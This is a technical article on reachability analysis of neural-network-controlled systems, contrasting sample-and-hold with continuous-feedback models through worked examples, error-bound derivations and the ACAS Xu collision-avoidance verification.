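# Piecewise-constant versus continuous control in the reachability analysis of neural-network-controlled systems

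## The two models of a control loop and what a safety proof computes

Reachability analysis is used to prove that a physical system stays safe. It computes a set that contains every state the system can enter from a range of starting points, and checks whether that set includes any states the designer wants to exclude. A simulation, by contrast, follows one run from one starting point. Researchers have extended reachability analysis to systems controlled by neural networks, such as cars that keep their distance, quadcopters and taxiing aircraft. Most analyses of these systems assume that the network reads the state at fixed times and holds its output constant until the next reading. A few let the output change continuously. These assumptions give different mathematical models of the same system, so a safety proof for one model does not automatically apply to the other.

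### The loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state x(t) is a list of numbers, such as positions, speeds and angles, that describe its condition at time t. The differential equation dx/dt = f(x, u) gives the rate at which the state changes under the control input u. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical example from an annual friendly competition between verification tools. One car follows another, and the control input is an acceleration command to the follower. The follower's real acceleration a lags behind the command according to da/dt = −2a + 2u − 0.0001v², where v is its speed and the last term is air drag. The leader brakes suddenly, and the tools must prove that the gap stays above a safe distance for the next five seconds.

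The network N supplies the command. It is already trained by the time of the proof, so N is a fixed function from state to control. In the car, it takes the set speed, the desired time gap, the follower's speed, the distance and the relative speed, and returns one number. Many controllers also run some ordinary code before and after the network to rescale numbers or pick the highest-scoring command, so N here stands for the network and this code together.

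Feeding the plant's state into N and N's output back into the plant makes a closed loop. (Open-loop verification is the smaller task of proving something about N alone, for instance that no input in a certain range produces an output above a limit.) The two models differ only in when N acts:

| | Held controller | Continuous feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Control | u(t) = N(x(kh)) for kh ≤ t < (k+1)h, with k = 0, 1, 2, … | u(t) = N(x(t)) at every t |
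| Closed loop | dx/dt = f(x(t), N(x(kh))) during period k | dx/dt = f(x, N(x)) |
| Other names | sample-and-hold, zero-order hold, piecewise-constant control | continuously actuated, infinite frequency |

The length h is the control period, and 1/h is the control frequency. The car's network has a period of 0.1 seconds, or a frequency of 10 Hz, so it computes the control fifty times in the five seconds that the proof must cover. The control in the plant's equation is constant during each period under the hold, whereas under continuous feedback the equation includes the whole network.

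Both models idealise the timing. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, use a held controller and make the common assumption that the network computes its output instantly. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, treat the timing more carefully. In their model, the command computed from one sample takes effect only at the start of the next period, so the computer has up to a full period to produce it. They also point out that a held command jumps at each update and that the modelled plant responds instantly, which is a common but not quite realistic simplification.

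### Reachable sets and verdicts

The reachable set at time t contains every state x(t) that some allowed starting state leads to. For a time interval, it is the union of the reachable sets at every instant in the interval. Schilling and colleagues note that deciding whether a given state belongs to the reachable set is already undecidable for nonlinear plants. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones. An analysis is sound if the set it computes does contain every reachable state.

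If the over-approximation for the whole time horizon does not overlap the unsafe states, no run enters them. If it does overlap them, the analysis is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states that no run reaches. To prove that every run reaches a goal, it is enough that the over-approximation for some time interval lies entirely inside the goal.

Such a computation covers a limited time. For proofs without a time limit, some methods build a cell abstraction, which divides the state space into a finite grid of cells and links one cell to another wherever the system may move from the first to the second. A search through the links shows which cells can ever lead to an unsafe one. An over-approximation that is too large makes this search less precise by adding links that correspond to no real motion.

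A tool ends with one of three verdicts. "Verified" means that the over-approximation proves that the system meets the requirement. "Falsified" means that the tool found an actual run that breaks the requirement. Ordinary simulation is not rigorous enough to establish this, so CORA, for example, first looks for a bad run by random simulation and then recomputes that run with sets. "Unknown" means that the tool found no bad run and either its sets were too large for a proof or it ran out of time.

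An "unknown" verdict thus reflects a tool's precision on a problem and shows neither that the system is safe nor that it is unsafe. In the 2026 competition, one task was to show that a double pendulum under a certain network keeps its angles and angular velocities within bounds for one second. CORA returned "unknown" after about six seconds. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified the same pendulum with the same network after splitting the set of starting states into 225 and 72 pieces, respectively. For a quadrotor, CORA and CROWN-Reach both verified the problem, but JuliaReach could not decide it. JuliaReach did succeed from a starting set a hundred times narrower in each of six dimensions, which suggests that its precision was the obstacle.

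### Bounding a network over a set of states

The plant side of the computation rests on an older theory of differential equations. The network side needs a way to bound N(x) for all x in a set at once, since nobody can evaluate it at infinitely many points. A network is a chain of simple operations, in which weighted sums alternate with an activation function such as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The cheapest method, interval bounds, carries a lowest and a highest possible value for every quantity from layer to layer. Methods of the CROWN kind carry straight lines instead. If the input z of a ReLU can lie anywhere between a negative number a and a positive number b, then

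αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ b(z − a)/(b − a), for any α between 0 and 1.

The tool starts at the output and substitutes such lines backwards through the layers until only the state is left. For a box X of states this gives matrices A₁, A₂ and vectors c₁, c₂ with

A₁x + c₁ ≤ N(x) ≤ A₂x + c₂ for every x in X.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in full. The procedure's bounds are much tighter than interval bounds because they track how one quantity depends on another.

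Suppose the state is a single number x between −1 and 1, the controller is u = −ReLU(x), and the plant's equation contains the sum x + u. The sum equals x when x is negative and zero otherwise, so its true range is [−1, 0]. Interval bounds put x in [−1, 1] and u in [−1, 0], and adding them gives [−2, 1], which is three times as wide. The linear bounds with α = 1 are −(x + 1)/2 ≤ u ≤ −x. Adding x to all sides gives (x − 1)/2 ≤ x + u ≤ 0, which yields the exact range [−1, 0] over the box. With α = 0, the upper bound would be 1, the same as with interval bounds. The choice of slope therefore matters, and current tools optimise it.

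The error in the interval calculation came from pairing x = 1 with u = 0, although the controller always outputs −1 at x = 1. Each state has its own control value, and this link is called the state-control dependency. An analysis that treats the set of states and the set of controls as independent loses this dependency and includes combinations that never occur. Schilling and colleagues found that when a plant tool and a network tool simply exchange sets, some dependency is lost in every control cycle, and the accumulated error soon makes the result useless.

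### Held control is not discrete time

It is easy to confuse a held controller with a fully discrete-time model, because both have a network that acts at times 0, h, 2h and so on. In the held model the plant still moves continuously between those times, and a proof has to cover the movement. A discrete-time model replaces the differential equation by a rule that jumps from one sample to the next. The usual rule is the Euler step,

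x(k+1) = x(k) + h·f(x(k), N(x(k))).

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a model of this kind, with no states between the numbered steps. The paper's definition of safety requires the system to avoid the unsafe states at each step.

Checking a system only at discrete instants can miss a collision. Clavière and colleagues study a collision-avoidance controller that updates its command once a second, for an aircraft flying at 700 feet per second and an intruder flying at 600. A collision means that the intruder comes within 500 feet of the aircraft. If the two met head-on and held their course, the distance would close at 1,300 feet per second, and the intruder would cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision circle in about 0.77 seconds. With one check per second, the intruder could be outside the circle at two consecutive checks despite having crossed it in between.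 Clavière and colleagues argue that an earlier analysis of the same controller was not totally sound because it examined only a set of discrete instants.

The Euler step also introduces its own error because it treats the rate of change as constant over the whole step. An exact discrete-time model would remove this error, but it still wouldn't describe the state between samples. *On the stability of nonlinear sampled-data systems and their continuous-time limits* (2022) defines such a model as one whose state coincides with that of the sampled system at the sampling instants. Exact models are usually unavailable for nonlinear plants because, as *On uniform asymptotic stability of time-varying parameterized discrete-time cascades* points out, deriving one requires solving the differential equation analytically over a sampling interval.

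Discrete time makes the analysis simpler. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, handle both discrete-time and continuous-time systems with one tool, and in the discrete case they do not need to integrate the plant between samples. The choice makes little difference to the analysis of the network. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018) treats the two problems as essentially the same once a method for bounding the network's output exists, since only the tools for the plant differ.

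The control period is different from the analysis step, which is the length of time over which a tool advances its sets before simplifying them and continuing. Shortening the analysis step changes only the calculation, whereas shortening the control period changes the system under study. NNV's *Neural Network Control Systems*, a guide to the toolbox NNV, lists the two as separate settings, and its example uses two analysis steps in each control period of 0.1 seconds. Shen and Chou make the analysis step much smaller than the control period. A tool that analyses continuous feedback still takes analysis steps, although the system has no control period.

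### Why assume a hold, and why not

The simplest argument for the hold is that digital controllers work that way. One converter samples the plant, a processor computes the control input, and another converter outputs it and holds it until the next update. *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (2020) adds that a network always needs some time to compute its output, and adopts the sampled model for practical systems. On this view, an analysis that omits the hold models a different system.

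The hold also makes the proof easier by splitting it into two steps. At the sampling instant, a network verifier bounds N over the current set of states. For the rest of the period, the control is an unknown constant, so a tool for ordinary differential equations can compute how the plant's state evolves. The aircraft case below shows these steps. Continuous feedback can't be split this way, because tools for differential equations generally can't take a large network inside the equation, and network verifiers handle inputs and outputs but not motion in time. The hold remains a standard assumption, and *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (November 2026) still starts from it.

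By contrast, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, see the fixed period as a simplification. A controller that updates more often acts on fresher measurements and usually performs better, and as the period shrinks towards zero the held loop approaches dx/dt = f(x, N(x)). They call this limit "the most accurate possible model" and try to verify it directly for a taxiing aircraft. Engineering practice gives this view some support, because engineers often design a controller in continuous time, implement it digitally, and trust that a high enough sampling rate will make it behave well.

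That trust is not a proof. *Reach-avoid Analysis for Sampled-data Systems with Measurement Uncertainties* (2023) warns that a controller that reaches its goal and avoids the unsafe states in continuous time may fail to do so when a hold is placed between it and the plant. If accuracy means closeness to the hardware, a model in which the processor never waits is hard to call "most accurate". A fixed period does not match the hardware exactly either. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues themselves conclude that practical systems run at neither a fixed nor a continuous frequency, and that most have a nominal period that fluctuates because of small errors.

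## A one-variable loop worked by hand under both models

A loop with one state variable and a linear controller has exact solutions under both models, so it is useful for checking the methods that real tools need. The plant here is dx/dt = x + u, and the controller is u = −3x. With u = 0 the plant is unstable, and its state grows by a factor of e, about 2.72, every second. The controller pushes the state back towards zero. It stands in for a neural network, and two ReLU neurons can compute it exactly, because −3x = 3·ReLU(−x) − 3·ReLU(x). The example and its numbers are the author's own calculation.

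### How the two loops behave

Under continuous feedback the equation becomes dx/dt = x − 3x = −2x. Its solution is x(t) = e^(−2t)·x(0), so every run shrinks towards zero without changing sign. A run that starts at 1 reaches e^(−2) ≈ 0.135 after one second.

Under the hold, the control during a period is the constant −3x_k, where x_k is the state at the last sampling instant. The plant then obeys dx/dt = x − 3x_k. The difference x − 3x_k starts the period at −2x_k and grows by the factor e^t, which gives

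x(t) = (3 − 2e^t)·x_k, with t measured from the sampling instant.

Each period therefore multiplies the state by 3 − 2e^h. With h = 0.1 the factor is 0.790, and ten periods take the state from 1 to 0.094. With h = 0.01 the factor is 0.980, and a hundred periods take it from 1 to 0.131. The gap to the continuous value is 0.041 for h = 0.1 and 0.0041 for h = 0.01. For short periods, the gap after one second is close to 0.41·h.

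Both held runs end closer to zero than the continuous one. As the state shrinks during a period, the held control input stays at the value computed from the earlier, larger state, so it pushes the state toward zero harder than continuous control would. Lengthening the period therefore speeds up the decay until h = ln 1.5, about 0.41 seconds, when the factor 3 − 2e^h is zero and the state reaches zero in a single period. With a longer period, the state overshoots and changes sign at every update. The loop still settles if the factor stays above −1, which requires e^h < 2, or h < ln 2 (about 0.69 seconds). At h = ln 2 the state alternates between 1 and −1 from sample to sample, and with longer periods it diverges.

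Neither model is always the more conservative one. If a run from 1 must fall below 0.1 within one second, the held loop with h = 0.1 meets the requirement and the continuous loop does not. If states below −0.2 are unsafe, the continuous loop is safe because it never goes negative, but the held loop with h = 0.5 is at −0.297 after its first period. That held loop is stable, so it would still pass a test of whether the state eventually settles.

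For u = −kx with k above 1, the same calculation gives a longest tolerable period of ln((k + 1)/(k − 1)). Increasing k from 3 to 10 raises the continuous loop's decay rate from 2 to 9 per second, but cuts the longest tolerable period from 0.69 to 0.20 seconds.

### Stability thresholds beyond this example

For linear plants with more variables, a matrix replaces the factor 3 − 2e^h. *A looped-functional approach for robust stability analysis of linear impulsive systems* (2012) rewrites a held loop as an impulsive system, which evolves smoothly except for jumps at certain instants. The held control becomes an additional state variable that stays constant between samples and jumps to its new value at each one. If the jumps are equally spaced, the system is stable exactly when all eigenvalues of the matrix that carries the state from one jump to the next have magnitude less than 1. For the loop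 above, the eigenvalues are 0 and 3 − 2e^h, so the limit on h is again ln 2.

Nonlinear plants rarely allow an exact test, and general theorems can be very cautious. *Regret Bounds for Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2020) proves one for loops that have a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity Q that falls along every run of the continuous loop. If Q falls fast enough and h satisfies

h ≤ min{1/L_f, 1/(γρ), 2(1 − γ)ρμ/(895·L_Q·L_f²·L_π²)},

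then Q also falls from each sample to the next under the hold. L_f and L_π limit how sharply the plant and the controller respond to changes, ρ is the rate at which Q falls, μ and L_Q describe the shape of Q, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the decay must survive. The choice Q = x²/2 fits the example, with ρ = 4, μ = 1/2, L_Q = L_f = 1 and L_π = 3. The last term then decides, and the theorem allows periods of just under 0.0005 seconds. That is about 2,000 updates a second for a loop that is stable with two.

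The theorem covers nonlinear, time-varying plants and controllers, so some slack is expected, but much of it comes from adding magnitudes without regard to sign. An intermediate step bounds the state's movement within one period by (1 + 3L_π)(e^(L_f·h) − 1) times its magnitude at the sample. In the example this factor is 10(e^h − 1), while the true factor is 2(e^h − 1). Part of the excess allows for a controller that changes with time. Without that allowance the factor is 4(e^h − 1), which is still twice the true value because the proof adds the plant's contribution of 1 to the controller's contribution of 3, although they have opposite signs.

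### What happens when the intervals lose the link

The same loss of sign is far more damaging in a reachability analysis, where it compounds. Suppose a tool tracks an interval of possible states and starts from [0.9, 1.1]. It computes the interval of possible controls, [−3.3, −2.7], and then treats the state and the control as independent. Over one period the plant obeys

x(h) = e^h·x_k + (e^h − 1)·u.

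The tool computes the upper bound from the largest state, 1.1, and the weakest control input, −2.7. It computes the lower bound from the smallest state, 0.9, and the strongest input, −3.3. Neither combination occurs in the real loop. With h = 0.1, the tool obtains [0.648, 0.932], whereas the true set is [0.711, 0.869]. The computed interval is wider than the initial interval, [0.9, 1.1], even though the true one is narrower.

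If the state interval has width w, the control interval has width 3w, and after one period the state interval has width e^h·w + 3(e^h − 1)·w. Each period therefore multiplies the width by 4e^h − 3. The table compares this growth with the true change over one second.

| Control period (seconds) | True width after 1 s, relative to the start | Computed width after 1 s, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
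| 0.5 | 0.088 | 12.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.094 | 33.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.131 | 51.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.135 | 54.3 |
| Continuous limit | 0.135 | 54.6 |

After one second with h = 0.1, the computed interval runs from about −3.3 to 3.4, while the true states lie between 0.085 and 0.104. If states below −2 or above 2 were unsafe, the analysis would return "unknown" even though the loop never comes near them.

Faster control makes this error somewhat worse, but only up to a limit. When the controller updates more often, the tool loses the dependency more often, but each loss acts on the plant for a shorter time. For small h the factor per period is about 1 + 4h, and the growth per second approaches e⁴ ≈ 54.6 as h shrinks, just as compound interest approaches a limit when it is added more often. Errors that a grid adds once per step have no such limit, as the emergency braking case shows.

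A held controller with the wrong sign, u = +3x, would multiply the state by exactly the same factor, 4e^h − 3. Dropping the dependency therefore widens the interval more than switching the controller off, which would widen it by a factor of only 2.72 in one second. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, describe this kind of analysis as treating the network as an adversary.

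Their own small example shows that the trouble does not require an unstable plant. It has two state variables and continuous feedback:

dx₁/dt = −2x₁ + x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁ − 2x₂ + u, with u = −3x₁ − 3x₂.

The plant is stable without the controller, and the controller makes it settle faster. The task is to find a box around zero that no run can leave. If the control can take any value the controller outputs somewhere in the box, no such box exists. At the midpoint of the upper edge, where x₁ = 0 and x₂ has its largest value b, the controller outputs −3b. But u = 3b is also allowed there, because the controller outputs it at the midpoint of the lower edge. Then dx₂/dt = −2b + 3b = b, and the state leaves the box.

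Splitting the starting interval into pieces reduces the excess, but a longer horizon requires more pieces. In the one-variable loop with h = 0.1, each piece still widens by a factor of 33.5 every second, so keeping the same accuracy for one more second takes 33.5 times as many pieces. The number can grow much faster with several state variables, because each may need splitting.

### Keeping the link

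The remedy is to describe the state and the control with the same unknown. The starting states are x = 1 + 0.1s, where s ranges from −1 to 1. The control is then u = −3 − 0.3s with the same s, and after one period of 0.1 seconds the plant's formula gives the exact reachable set, x = 0.790 + 0.079s. The width now shrinks as it should at every control frequency and under continuous feedback.

A real network is not exactly linear, so a tool has to add an error term. Suppose a verifier proves that the network's output always lies within ε of −3x. If the tool keeps track of how the control input depends on the state, each period multiplies the half-width of the set by 3 − 2e^h and then adds (e^h − 1)·ε. For any period up to 0.41 seconds, the half-width settles at ε/2, the same value as under continuous feedback. Errors in bounding the network therefore need not accumulate if the analysis retains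 the controller's stabilising effect. *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) warns that this effect is easily lost when the plant and the controller are bounded naively.

Tools implement this idea differently. Shen and Chou add the held control to the state as a variable with du/dt = 0 and represent plant and controller with the same Taylor models, which are polynomials plus an interval that bounds the remaining error. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) works in discrete time, where one option is to append the plant's update rule to the network as a further layer. A network verifier then bounds the next state directly instead of bounding the control first.

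A method for continuous feedback that takes less computation keeps part of the link between state and control by treating each edge of a box separately. This is enough in one dimension, because the upper end of an interval [a, b] is the single state b, with control −3b and velocity −2b. In two dimensions, an edge still contains many states. Jafarpour and colleagues find that in their example the edge method proves that trajectories starting in a box stay there if the box's width in x₁ is between 0.5 and 1.25 times its width in x₂. Substituting the controller into the plant's equations raises the upper limit to 2.5. For networks, they get a similar effect by combining linear bounds on the network with bounds on the plant's derivatives, which takes more computation.

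### A general bound on the distance between the two models

The exact gap between the held and continuous loops was easy to find for the linear example. For a general plant and network, a standard bound on the gap uses three Lipschitz constants, which are upper limits on how much an output changes per unit of change in the input. L_x limits how much the plant's rate of change f varies with the state when the control is fixed, L_u how much f varies with the control when the state is fixed, and L_N how much the network's output varies with the state. In the example, L_x = 1, L_u = 1 and L_N = 3.

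Start both loops from the same state and let d(t) be the distance between them at time t. Two effects make it grow. First, the loops are in different states, and the difference in their speeds from this cause is at most L·d, where L = L_x + L_u·L_N. Second, the held network acts on an old state. If the state moves by at most s within a period, the old control differs from the current one by at most L_N·s, which changes the speed by at most L_u·L_N·s. Together,

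d′ ≤ L·d + L_u·L_N·s.

Grönwall's inequality, a standard result that turns such a limit on a growth rate into a limit on the quantity itself, then gives

d(T) ≤ (L_u·L_N/L)·s·(e^(LT) − 1).

The second effect has the form of a bounded disturbance acting on the continuous loop, and the quadcopter case uses it that way.

The movement s has a bound of the same type. Niu, Zhang and Clark (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control Synthesis for Unknown Sampled-Data Systems via Control Barrier Functions*, prove that the state moves by at most (β/Θ)(e^(Θh) − 1) in a period, where β is the highest speed that any safe state and any allowed control can produce, and Θ is the plant's Lipschitz constant for the worst allowed control. For states between −1 and 1 and controls between −3 and 3, the example has β = 4 and Θ = 1. The bound is then twice the true movement, because β pairs the state 1 with the control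 +3. Their bound is for plants with unknown dynamics. When the loop is known, its top speed of 2 at the sampling instants can replace β, which gives s = 2(e^h − 1). This value is exact for the first period from x = 1.

Since s shrinks in proportion to h, the bound proves that the held loop approaches the continuous one over any fixed time as the period goes to zero. It is much less useful for estimating the gap between them. In the example, L is 4, and after one second the bound is 0.81 for h = 0.01 and 8.5 for h = 0.1. The true gaps are 0.0041 and 0.041, about two hundred times smaller. Using the bound to guarantee a gap below 0.01 at that time would require roughly 8,000 updates a second, when about 40 are enough. With h = 0.01, the bound reaches 7.3 million after five seconds, although both loops are then within 0.0001 of zero.

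*Formalising the Continuous/Discrete Modeling Step* (Banach, Zhu and colleagues, 2011) makes the same comparison for a braking train. The train's deceleration follows a schedule in time and does not depend on the state, so there is no state-control dependency to lose. The deceleration rises steadily in the continuous version and in equal steps in the held version, adjusted so that both trains stop at the same moment. The paper's general bound on the gap contains the factor e^T, where T is the stopping time, but the exact difference in stopping distance contains no exponential. For a train that brakes from 20 metres per second to rest in 60 seconds, with one step a second, the paper's formulas give stopping distances of 800 metres for the continuous version and about 797 metres for the held one. The general bound on the difference is about 7 × 10²⁵ metres. A fine enough discretisation can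 make even this bound as small as one likes, as the paper points out, but no real controller could update that often.

The exponential arises because a Lipschitz constant bounds the size of a response but not its direction. The constants 1, 1 and 3 fit both u = −3x and u = +3x. With u = +3x the loop is dx/dt = 4x, and small differences grow by a factor of e⁴ each second. A bound that uses only these constants must also hold for that loop, so it grows at the same rate as the intervals computed without the dependency between state and control.

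A one-sided Lipschitz constant, unlike the ordinary one, distinguishes contracting systems from expanding ones. It limits how fast two runs of the same system can move apart, and it is negative if they move together. *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara et al., 2026) uses it to study how many simulated runs are needed to estimate a reachable set. An earlier version of the analysis used the ordinary constant. In the paper's experiments on two-dimensional systems, the measured error followed the one-sided constant rather than the ordinary one.

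The continuous loop in the example has a one-sided constant of −2. Putting −2 in place of L in the first term of the inequality for d gives

d(T) ≤ 1.5·s·(1 − e^(−2T)).

For h = 0.01, this bound is 0.026 after one second and never exceeds 0.031. It is about six times the true gap at one second, mainly because it assumes that the state moves as much in every period as in the first. However, the proof must keep the sign of the growth rate throughout to get this bound. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) bounds how far a state drifts between two control updates. It starts from a growth rate that may be negative, but replaces it with its absolute value before applying Grönwall's inequality. This step is valid, but when the rate is negative, it replaces decay with growth at the same rate.

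For linear systems the one-sided constant is easy to compute. *Modeling collective behaviors* (2018) defines it as the largest eigenvalue of the average of the system's matrix and its transpose, and notes that bounds from ordinary matrix norms are often too conservative. The two-variable loop of Jafarpour and colleagues has a one-sided constant of about −1.9 and an ordinary one of about 5.4. With the one-sided constant, the distance between any two runs is guaranteed to shrink to at most 15% of its initial value in a second, while the ordinary constant allows it to grow about 220-fold. A stable system does not always have a negative one-sided constant, because its runs can separate for a while before they converge. Getting a negative value may then require a different measure of distance.

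With a network in the loop, the analysis must derive the one-sided constant from the plant and the network together. If its only information about the network is a Lipschitz constant of 3, the smallest constant it can prove for the example is +4. Proving −2 requires signed bounds on the network's slope.

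## Aircraft collision avoidance: how a held controller is verified, and when the hold belongs to the system

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, issues one of five advisories every second: "clear of conflict" (fly on), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looks up its advisories in tables of more than two gigabytes, too large for older onboard computers. A replacement of about three megabytes approximates the tables with 45 neural networks, and Clavière and colleagues set out to prove that it prevents collisions. Their analysis shows in detail how the hold separates the network from the plant. For this kind of controller, the hold is also part of the system, because the closed loop may have no solution without it.

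### The loop

Clavière and colleagues study two aircraft at the same altitude. The state consists of the intruder's position and heading relative to the protected aircraft, and the speeds of both aircraft. The intruder flies straight, and both speeds stay constant. At equal altitude the controller uses only 5 of its 45 networks, one for each advisory that may currently be in force. Each network computes a score for each of the five advisories from the state, and the controller chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The advisories are to fly straight or to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. A run starts when the intruder comes within the sensors' range of 8,000 feet and ends when it leaves that range, which should take at most 20 seconds.

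### One control period, step by step

The tool describes the reachable states as a list of pairs. Each pair consists of a box of plant states and the advisory in force. Suppose that in one pair the advisory is "clear of conflict". The box places the intruder 7,000 to 7,100 feet ahead and up to 20 feet to the left, with a relative heading between 3.10 and 3.14 radians, so it is coming almost straight at the aircraft. (The numbers in this example are the author's own calculation.) The tool then does the following for the next second:

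1. It bounds the five scores over the box, using the network that belongs to "clear of conflict". An advisory drops out if its lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of another. Suppose that "clear of conflict" and "strong left" remain.
2. It propagates the plant for one second with the turn rate fixed at zero. A validated integrator, which is a numerical solver that also bounds its own error, computes one box for the whole second and a smaller one for its end. The intruder comes about 1,300 feet closer and drifts 1 to 25 feet to the left. During the second it is therefore 5,700 to 7,100 feet ahead and up to 45 feet to the left. At the end it is 5,700 to 5,801 feet ahead and 1 to 45 feet to the left.
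3. It checks the box for the whole second against the unsafe states, which begin at a distance of 500 feet. There is no overlap.
4. It pairs the end box with each advisory that remained in step 1, and passes both pairs on to the next second.

Clavière and colleagues divide each second into ten analysis steps, each with its own box, because a single box around the curved path for the whole second would contain many unreachable states.

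The tool therefore has to bound the network's output only once per period, over a box it has already computed, and the integrator works with a constant turn rate. Continuous feedback would make the calculation circular. The control would depend on the state at every instant, so bounding the controls during a step would require bounds on the states during that step, which in turn depend on the controls.

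The short list of advisories also helps. In the one-variable loop, treating the state and the control as independent intervals made the computed set grow rapidly. Here each advisory is a single value attached to its own box, which preserves most of the dependency between state and control. Some of that dependency is still lost when a box crosses a decision boundary, as in the example, where each state leads to one advisory but the tool pairs the whole end box with both advisories.

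Each pair can branch into five new ones every second, so a single pair can become about 95 trillion after 20 seconds. Clavière and colleagues therefore keep at most five pairs for each starting box. If there are more, the tool merges the two closest boxes with the same advisory into the smallest box that contains both. This step is sound, but it adds states that no run reaches.

### The one-second delay

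Step 1 determines the advisory for the following second because the model allows a full period for the computation. The new advisory takes effect only when that second begins, so one proof covers every computation time below one second. If the advisory took effect as soon as it was ready, the switching times would vary. This complication comes up again with the quadcopter.

Because of the delay, an advisory is based on a state that is one second old when the turn begins and two seconds old when the next advisory replaces it. Two aircraft flying head-on come 2,600 feet closer in those two seconds.

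Delay can also make a stable loop unstable. In the one-variable loop dx/dt = x + u, suppose that the control is −3 times the previous sample instead of the current one. The samples then follow

x_(k+1) = e^h·x_k − 3(e^h − 1)·x_(k−1).

This sequence settles only if 3(e^h − 1) is below 1, so the limit on the period falls from 0.69 seconds to ln(4/3), or about 0.29 seconds. Schilling and colleagues assume that computation is instantaneous. Under that assumption, this loop could be proved stable with a period of 0.5 seconds, but the state would diverge if the real processor needed the whole period to compute its output.

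### What the analysis proved

A single box cannot describe the starting states, because the intruder starts somewhere on a circle around the aircraft, and a box around that circle also contains its centre, where the two aircraft collide. Clavière and colleagues divided the circle into 629 arcs and the possible headings into 316 ranges, which gives 198,764 boxes. When the proof failed for a box, they split it into eight and tried again, up to twice.

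After about 12 days on a machine with 24 processor cores, the analysis had proved the system safe for 90.3% of the starting states. The result for the rest was "unknown". The proof succeeded in around 75% of cases when the intruder approached from the front left or front right, compared with 85% to 100% elsewhere. Clavière and colleagues take this as a sign that these encounters are the most critical. The rate could also be lower because the boxes there straddle more decision boundaries, which would make the analysis less precise without making the flight more dangerous. Clavière and colleagues suggest that an aircraft could switch to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in a state without a proof.

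### Controllers with continuous-valued outputs

A network that outputs an acceleration or a torque can produce infinitely many values, so a tool cannot keep a separate box for each. It can instead express the state and the control in terms of the same unknowns, as the one-variable example did with s. Taylor models, which extend this idea to nonlinear plants, consist of a polynomial plus an error interval, such as −0.5s² + 3s + [−0.1, 0.1] with s between −1 and 1. Unlike a box, a Taylor model records which end state belongs to which starting state.

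Shen and Chou use Taylor models to analyze held controllers. At each sampling instant, a network verifier expresses the control as a Taylor model in the same unknowns that describe the state. The tool then advances the state and the constant control together through several short analysis steps until the next sample.

The one-variable loop shows how such a step works. The starting states are x = 1 + 0.1s, and the held control is u = −3 − 0.3s. The tool begins with the guess that x stays constant, inserts it into the right-hand side x + u, and integrates to get a better guess. This procedure is called Picard iteration. Two rounds give

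x(t) ≈ (1 + 0.1s) − (2 + 0.2s)(t + t²/2).

To bound the error, the tool tries the interval [−0.0005, 0.0005], adds it to the polynomial and integrates once more. For all times up to 0.1 seconds, the result differs from the polynomial by between −0.00042 and 0.00005. Because this range lies inside the trial interval, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true solution also differs from the polynomial by an amount in that interval. If the range had not fit, the tool would have tried a larger interval. At the end of the period, x is 0.790 + 0.079s plus this small error, and the next control can again use the same s.

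A real network adds its own error. CROWN-style linear bounds normally use two lines with different slopes, but a Taylor model has only one polynomial. Shen and Chou therefore require the upper and lower lines to be parallel, so that the gap between them becomes the error interval. This loses some precision. For u = −ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, the closest parallel lines are −x/2 − 1/2 and −x/2. They give a range of [−1, 0.5] for x + u, whereas the earlier lines with different slopes gave the exact range, [−1, 0].

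CROWN takes a box as input, so earlier tools that combine it with Taylor models typically convert the Taylor model to a box before bounding the network, according to Shen and Chou. If two state variables always rise and fall together, the states lie along a diagonal, but the box contains the whole square around it, and the bounds have to hold everywhere in the square. Shen and Chou avoid this by inserting the Taylor model into the network as an extra first layer, so that CROWN works on the box of unknowns.

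Schilling and colleagues preserve dependencies with less access to the inner workings of the tools. They keep the Taylor model of the state from one control period to the next and replace only the part that describes the control. They tested this on a unicycle model with 50 control periods, in which the runs reach the target only at the last moment. The toolbox NNV, which loses many dependencies when it passes sets between its plant and network analyses, ran out of memory on this problem. With the starting set split into 24 boxes, their method took 93 seconds to prove that every run reaches the target.

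Taylor models slow the growth of the error but do not stop it. In Shen and Chou's tests on a quadrotor, the interval-based tool immrax returned infinitely large sets in up to 95% of trials over ten steps, while their own tool produced much tighter sets. But on horizons up to five times longer than in their main tests, their tool returned infinitely large sets in 42% of the runs with a held controller. Splitting the ranges of the three attitude angles reduced this to 24%.

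### A discrete-time variant and the problem of steep networks

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, replace Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials, which fit a function across a whole interval and not just around its midpoint. They model the loop in discrete time. The network acts once per control period, and a fixed numerical integration formula approximates the plant's motion during that period. Their proofs therefore hold for the formula and only at the sampling instants. They explain that a proof for the physical plant would also need a bound on the formula's error in each step and a set that covers the states between steps. Neither depends on the choice of polynomial, so leaving them out does not distort the comparison between Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials. The omission would matter for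 ACAS Xu, where an intruder can cross the collision circle between two samples.

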